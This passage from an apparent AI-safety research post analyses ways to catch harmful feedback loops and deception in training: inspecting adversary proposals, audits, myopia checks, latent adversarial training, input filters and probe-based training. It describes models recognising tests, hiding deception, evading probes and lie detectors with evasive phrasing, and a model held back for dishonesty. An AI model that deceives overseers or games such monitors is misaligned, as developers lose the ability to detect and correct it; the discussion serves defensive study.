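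If the overseer instead counts everything the model and its successors will ever receive, the loop remains, because the present proposal affects later updates, and those affect later inputs both in training and after release. This variant also adds a new way for acting on a proposal to make the proposed inputs more likely, since any that developers add to training count toward the total. Suppose a million training inputs and nine million deployment inputs are still to come. If the adversary proposes a class of jailbreaks and developers respond by making them 5% of the remaining training inputs, those 50,000 jailbreaks will make up 0.5% of all the inputs still to come, even if no real user ever tries one.

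Developers can avoid this by using counterfactual deployment to choose what to train against, and separately estimating how the model might affect the outside world before training ends. That estimate would still depend on later updates, but developers can make it less sensitive to them by restricting what the model can reach during training.

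## Can inspection of the proposed inputs, or of the model, catch a harmful fixed point?

The commenter who objected to Hubinger's formula also suggested inspecting the adversary's proposed pseudo-inputs. The probability the overseer assigns to a pseudo-input is its forecast of how likely that situation is to arise after release. If it assigns a high probability to a strange and worrying one, someone should find out why before training continues.

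Unlike counterfactual deployment, inspecting the proposed inputs to forecast where the feedback loop is heading leaves the loop in place. Other methods examine or restrict the model itself and need no forecast.

### Reading proposals as forecasts

The suggestion was only a sentence long, and this is one way to carry it out. In every round, developers record the pseudo-input, the model version, and the overseer's probabilities that the situation arises and that the model behaves unacceptably if it does. They need both probabilities because very different cases can produce the same penalty. The earlier penalty of 0.045 came from a 5% chance of meeting the factors of RSA-2048 and a 90% chance of misbehaving on them. It could also come from a 90% chance that operators have disabled the monitoring and a 5% chance that the model then misbehaves. Training treats these cases alike, but a 90% chance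 of disabled monitoring is alarming however the model behaves.

Someone outside the training process should judge the records, because Hubinger builds the overseer out of the model in training and the two may share blind spots. The inspector asks whether a situation is harmful and whether releasing the model makes it more likely. For the second question, the overseer can estimate the situation's probability again, assuming that developers never release the model. If "users are writing from a war zone" has a 10% chance either way, the release isn't the cause. If "the hospital has nobody left who can check a diagnosis" has a 40% chance with the release and 5% without it, the release is probably the cause.

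After an alarm, developers pause the run, save the model and look into the overseer's reasons. They can also restart the forecast from a different figure. In the earlier example with three self-fulfilling forecasts of an organized attack, an overseer that had settled at 85% would settle at 15% if restarted from 10%. Developers would then know that the alarming forecast was only one of several that could come true. If every restart leads back to the same forecast, they have to change the model or their plans for releasing it.

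### How many alarms would be real?

Suppose 1 round in 100 is heading toward a harmful fixed point, and the inspector flags 90% of those rounds and 5% of the rest. Out of 10,000 rounds, the inspector flags 90 of the 100 harmful ones and 495 of the 9,900 harmless ones, so only 90 of the 585 flags, or about 15%, are correct. If each flag takes an hour to investigate, one person working full time would need about 15 weeks to check them all.

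The table shows how this changes under other assumptions.

| Assumption, for 10,000 rounds | Flags | True flags | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 round in 100 is harmful; inspector flags 90% of harmful rounds and 5% of others | 585 | 90 | 15% |
| Only 1 round in 1,000 is harmful | 509 | 9 | 2% |
| Inspector flags only 1% of harmless rounds | 189 | 90 | 48% |
| A second, independent inspector with the same error rates must agree | 106 | 81 | 77% |

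Requiring a second inspector to agree greatly reduces false alarms if the two make independent mistakes, although together they miss 19 harmful rounds instead of 10. But inspectors with similar training will tend to flag the same harmless proposals. Repeated alarms from one inspector are also weaker evidence than they seem. A run heading towards a harmful fixed point should keep producing similar proposals, and so repeated alarms, but an inspector who wrongly flags a proposal once will probably flag it again in the next round.

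### How inspection can fail

Some harmful proposals describe everyday requests, such as "A user wants reassurance about a personal decision." If the overseer expects such requests to rise from 2% of conversations to 30%, people may be coming to depend on the model, but an inspector who reads only the description would see nothing wrong. The inspector therefore needs to compare the forecast frequency with the present one.

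Other harmful situations would never reach the inspector, because the adversary searches for situations with a high penalty, and the penalty is close to zero wherever the model behaves acceptably. Suppose a release leaves hospitals without anyone who can check a diagnosis, while the model keeps giving honest and competent advice. The penalty there would be low, so the adversary's search would not favor this situation, however likely it is. To catch such cases, developers would have to ask the overseer separately how it expects the world to change after the release.

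The adversary may also produce too many strange proposals. Tava's attackers repeated similar attacks when they were rewarded only for success, so developers might add a reward for variety. If the added variety made the inspector flag 20% of harmless rounds instead of 5%, only about 4% of flagged rounds would be harmful. Developers could ignore proposals to which the overseer assigns very low probability, but this would work only if its probabilities are roughly right.

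The most serious failure happens when developers train the adversary to avoid being flagged. If they penalize it for every flag, it may learn to describe the same dangers in blander words. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* argues that a system is more likely to exploit a helper, such as an automated checker, when the helper supplies the system's training signal, and less likely when the system's training goal is largely independent of the helper's output.

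Suppose that after such training the inspector flags only 10% of harmful rounds and 0.5% of the others. It would then raise about 60 flags in 10,000 rounds, and about 17% of them would be correct. Developers would see a tenth as many flags as before, with about the same share correct, and might conclude that training had gone well. But the inspector would now miss 90 harmful rounds instead of 10. To detect this, developers could secretly mix in proposals that they know are harmful and never use in training. The share of these that the inspector flags would fall from 90% to 10%.

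### Treating a discovered failure as a near miss

Christiano advised in 2018 that when an alarm turns out to be real, developers should train against the failure and continue only if they have a great deal of faith in their methods. If their tools reveal a potential catastrophe and they feel at all shaky about their ability to guarantee safety, he thinks they should treat it as a near miss and seriously rework the project.

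Finding one failure suggests that there are others. If a tool finds half of all catastrophic failures, there is on average one undiscovered failure for each one it finds. Training away the known failures leaves the others in place and removes evidence that something was wrong with the process that produced them. Fixing failures one by one is more reasonable with a tool that finds 99% of them, because far fewer remain.

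Applying the advice to every flag would be impractical, since about six out of seven flags in the main example are false. It makes more sense to apply it only to confirmed failures that could be catastrophic. OpenAI partly followed this approach when it held back GPT-6.1 Astra, although a milder form of the same dishonesty remained in GPT-6.2.

### Audits and rare failures

Auditors who read a model's answers have better evidence than an inspector who reads descriptions, as long as someone can produce the inputs. Williams and colleagues run an automated audit on simulated deployments to look for kinds of misconduct nobody is tracking yet. When they applied it retrospectively to GPT-5.1, they found that it would have caught "calculator hacking" before release, the only significant new misconduct they knew of in ChatGPT across the releases they studied. They regard this as limited evidence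 that the audit is sensitive, because it rests on one fairly common behaviour. They also predicted that GPT-5.4 would show no new kind of misconduct at a rate of about 3 in 100,000 or more, and an audit of real conversations found none.

They also compared ordinary conversations with a set of prompts that had caused misbehaviour in the past. For disallowed content whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the difficult prompts predicted the direction of the change 54% of the time, close to chance, while simulation with ordinary conversations predicted it 92% of the time. Alarming inputs are good for finding failures, but they seem to be a poor guide to which failures will become more common, so an inspector who looks only at alarming proposals could misjudge what training will change.

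When a proposal is turned into a test, the model may recognize the test and behave better than it would after release. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real use, it classified at least 98.9% of the records from every group of traditional tests as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations. Simulated deployments looked much more like real use. The audits also depend on the model's written reasoning revealing what it intends, which may not hold for future models.

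Developers can also measure a particular behaviour directly. Bloom, a 2025 tool described in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026), measures how often and how severely a specified behaviour occurs across generated scenarios. It could help developers investigate an alarm, but they must first decide which behaviour to look for.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to forecast failures too rare to appear in a test. For each query, they estimate the probability that the model would give a harmful answer, which may be above zero even if the model usually refuses. They found that the highest of these probabilities grows predictably with the number of queries. Its negative logarithm shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold.

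For example, suppose the most dangerous of 100 queries succeeds once in 10,000 attempts (10⁻⁴), and the most dangerous of 1,000 succeeds once in 1,000 (10⁻³). The exponent has gone from −4 to −3, three-quarters of its original size. The method would apply the same ratio to each further tenfold increase in queries. It would forecast an exponent of −2.25 for 10,000 queries, or about one success in 180 attempts, and −1.69 for 100,000 queries, or about one in 50.

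Jones and colleagues tested this forecasting method on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used up to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst result among up to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure 72% of the time. They were too low, which is the more dangerous error, 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method.

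The method assumes that attackers don't adapt and that the test queries come from the same distribution as the deployment queries, so it extrapolates only to more queries of the same kind. The same-distribution assumption is reasonable if a series of releases has reached a stable model, because the same model keeps receiving similar inputs. Developers could then use the method to measure how dangerous that model is. The method is less useful while the inputs are still changing, which is when developers most need to know where the loop is heading.

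### Checking the model for myopia

Hubinger's preferred alternative, checking the model for a property such as myopia, needs no pseudo-inputs. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) describes a myopic model as one that chooses its output by a fixed standard rather than for the output's consequences. The standard might be how closely the output matches what a specified group of people would answer.

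Deceiving the developers during training benefits a model only later. If the overseer can verify that the model is myopic, meaning that it gives no weight to later consequences, it can rule out this kind of deception without listing situations or estimating how likely they are. The check therefore doesn't depend on a forecast that the adversary's proposals could make wrong. Hubinger also thinks that myopia may be easier to verify than deception is to detect, because a deceptive model might try to hide its reasoning.

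Myopia would also remove one reason for a model to influence the loop. Hubinger mentions that a non-myopic model trained to imitate a person who consults it might simplify its answers to make that person easier to predict. The same incentive led score-maximizing forecasters to make events more predictable.

A myopic model can still reach a harmful fixed point. The navigation app's forecast leads drivers to fill the country road, even though the app gives no weight to consequences. A forecaster trained with a stop-gradient can likewise settle on the 85% forecast without any incentive to make an attack more likely. Passing a myopia check would show that the model isn't steering towards a bad outcome, but people's reactions to its forecasts might still produce one.

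In one proposal Hubinger reviews, the overseer inspects the model at intervals, often enough to catch deception when it first appears. Hubinger credits the interpretability researcher Chris Olah with the idea that such a check gives developers a "mulligan", since they can throw the model away and start again if they find something wrong.

Restarting training after a failed check is safer than training against the check, but it still selects for models that pass. Suppose half of all training runs produce a deceptive model, and the check catches 90% of those and passes every honest model. Developers who restart until a model passes will end up with a deceptive one about 9% of the time. If 90% of runs produce a deceptive model, that figure rises to about 47%. Restarting the same process helps only if that process produces honest models fairly often, which is another reason to change the process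 after a near miss.

### Disturbing the model's internal state

Latent adversarial training avoids the forecast in a different way. *Latent Adversarial Training* calls the model the Agent and its adversary the Surgeon. Each round has three steps:

1. The Agent processes an ordinary input, producing internal activations and an output.
2. The Surgeon looks for a change to those activations that makes the output score badly.
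3. Training updates the Agent to do well despite the change, which it treats as given.

Suppose the Agent misbehaves only when it sees the factors of RSA-2048. It may contain an activation that acts as a switch, turning on when the factors appear. The Surgeon can turn on this switch without knowing the factors, and nobody has to estimate when mathematicians will publish them.

The Surgeon needs limits, because it could make any model produce a harmful word by changing the activations just before the output. The post suggests keeping it away from the last few layers, letting it change perhaps 10% of the activations in a layer, and limiting the size of each change. If the Agent always fails, the limits are too loose. Developers can start with strict limits and relax them as the Agent improves. The post also recommends a Surgeon much simpler than the Agent, because a capable Surgeon with its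 own goals could use its access to teach the Agent to serve those goals.

The method must begin before deception becomes established, while any switch is still simple enough to find. According to the post, it is useless once the model is robustly deceptive. A reader asked whether this training would encourage the Agent to scramble its internal workings. Another replied that the Agent could do this deliberately only if it knew and could control its own activations.

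Developers also need a way to recognize a bad output. If the harm comes from how people react to good outputs, the Surgeon has nothing to find. Without a forecast, some training may also be wasted on internal states that would never occur in use.

### Accepting only familiar inputs

Another option, which Hubinger suggested in 2019, is to release a model only in situations that it would consider likely to appear in training. A related idea is to train the model until it no longer expects deployment to differ from training. If the model can't tell the two apart, it can't choose to misbehave only in deployment.

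Filtering inputs addresses the loop more directly than the other methods, because it is meant to keep the deployment distribution fixed whichever model the developers release. But a filter that checks one input at a time can't control how often each kind occurs. Suppose medical questions make up 0.1% of training data and rise to 10% of requests after release. Each question may look familiar even though the share of medical questions has grown a hundredfold. To restore the original mix, the developers would have to reject more than 99% of the medical questions, which few users would accept.

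Users may also reword rejected requests until the filter accepts them, and attackers will try to make theirs look ordinary. If developers later train on what people send and widen the filter to match, the feedback loop returns. An agent that works for days can also get into situations unlike anything in training through its own actions.

Even a perfect filter gives only a statistical guarantee, and the risk of an unacceptable act grows with the length of deployment, according to Hubinger's earlier calculation. A deceptive model that can't recognize deployment could also misbehave at random, on the chance that training has ended.

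### Does training against a check teach the model to pass it?

Training against any of the model checks may only teach the model to look as though it passes, an objection that a reader raised to Hubinger's acceptability check. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure becomes less reliable when people use it as a target.

Hubinger replied that developers who act before the model becomes deceptive face only ordinary overfitting. He hoped to use the check to enforce an easily verified condition, such as myopia, so that deception would never begin.

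Keeping the check out of training isn't clearly safer. In 2020, Hubinger thought inspection after training might catch a model with a somewhat mistaken goal but would probably fail against one actively deceiving the inspector, so he thought preventing deception would probably require checks during training.

Recent experiments with *probes* test part of this argument. A probe is a small classifier that uses a model's activations to estimate, for example, whether the model is being dishonest. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) used probes as the only alignment signal, with a penalty to limit how far the model drifted from the original. One version froze the probes before training, and another updated them after every change to the model, using the same labelled examples each time.

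In the harmfulness experiments, the frozen probes stopped detecting a problem even though the models still gave harmful answers, with scores above 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1. Training had moved the models' activations past the probes' fixed boundaries without changing their behaviour enough. This didn't require any model to be deceptive, which supports Hubinger's description of the problem as overfitting. The result also shows that an overfitted check can fail completely, and that training can hide a model's activations from a probe even if the model has no information about them.

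Updating the probes worked much better. Harmful answers became less common, and the honesty score of the open model Qwen3-14B rose from 0.47 to between 0.63 and 0.75 on a test that pressures models to contradict what they believe. General ability changed little. New probes not used in training could still distinguish honest from dishonest text almost perfectly, and harmful from harmless text about as well as before.

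These results give some reason to hope that developers can solve the overfitting problem, but the models didn't always learn what the researchers wanted. When asked how to make a bomb, one explained how to cook a "bomb" dish of chicken fajitas. Others often produced broken text. Explicit refusals made up at most 1% of responses from the selected models. A probe can identify what to avoid in training, but it doesn't describe a good answer. The jailbreaks in the tests weren't designed to defeat the probes, so the results don't show how the models would do against an attacker who knew about the probes.

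The training method also affects how well probes can detect harmful behavior afterwards. Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity*, trained a one-billion-parameter model to give fewer toxic replies, then tested how well new probes could recognize toxicity, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. New probes scored 0.93 when a probe had been used to choose between pairs of answers during training, but only 0.77 when an ordinary text classifier had been used instead, so training without a probe damaged detection more. Another method penalized the model directly for activations that the probe classified as toxic. This made the original probes slightly less accurate, but retraining them recovered most of the loss. Wehner and Fritz ran each experiment only once and describe the results as noisy.

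*Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) found that training with a lie detector could make models either honest or evasive. Some models learned to use evasive language and partial truths, which the detector rated as less likely to be lies. The paper concludes that the method is safest with a very accurate detector and a strong penalty for drifting from an honest reference model.

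Researchers disagree about whether to train on a model's internals. One side wants to keep interpretability tools out of training so that they can serve as a held-out test. In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (2026), the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda agrees that losing this test would be a serious setback, but points out that nobody has shown it works well enough to rely on. He expects training with frozen probes to be fairly safe, because developers could probably train new probes afterwards. He worries more about regularly retraining the probes as the model trains, since that might teach the model to represent things in ways no probe could read.

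The Zurich and Tübingen experiments didn't find that effect, although Nanda was right that retraining would make the method more effective. They used small models and fairly gentle training, so stronger pressure might still produce it. A commenter under Nanda's post also warned that if developers train against a model's internals and the bad behaviour disappears, they have no deeper level to check, whereas developers who train against behaviour can still check the model's written reasoning and then its internals.

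For myopia, the biggest gap in the evidence may be the lack of labeled examples. The researchers could update their probes because they had examples of harmful and harmless text, and they could confirm the improvement by reading the models' answers. Developers don't have a collection of models known to be secretly planning for 2030, and a deceptive model and a myopic one might give identical answers throughout training. Hubinger's reply is therefore more convincing for failures that people can recognize in a model's answers than for the hidden deception that worried him most.

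### What each method assumes and misses

| Method | What developers must assume | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Inspecting proposals | The overseer's forecasts are roughly right and the inspector is independent of training | Ordinary-looking harms, and harms in which the model behaves well |
| Auditing answers and forecasting rare failures | Test inputs resemble what people will send | New kinds of input, and attackers who adapt |
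| Checking for myopia | The overseer can read the property from the model's internals | Harm caused by people's reactions to a myopic model |
| Latent adversarial training | The Surgeon can reach the relevant internal state before deception sets in | Well-hidden triggers, and harm from outputs that look good |
| Accepting only familiar inputs | The filter recognizes unfamiliar inputs, and users tolerate refusals | Changes in how often familiar inputs occur, and random misbehaviour |
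| Training against updated probes | Good labelled examples exist, and new probes remain accurate | Properties that nobody can label, and unwanted ways of satisfying the probe |

Disabled monitoring is an example of why developers might combine these methods. Suppose operators will switch off the monitoring because the model has passed every test. A myopia check could show that the model isn't optimizing for this outcome, and latent adversarial training could make it behave better once the monitoring is off. A filter for familiar inputs would have no effect if the model's inputs look the same with or without monitoring. None of these methods would reveal that the operators are about to switch it off. An inspector could learn this from the overseer's forecast, but would have to ask about it if the model would behave perfectly without monitoring, because the adversary would then have no reason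 to propose the situation.
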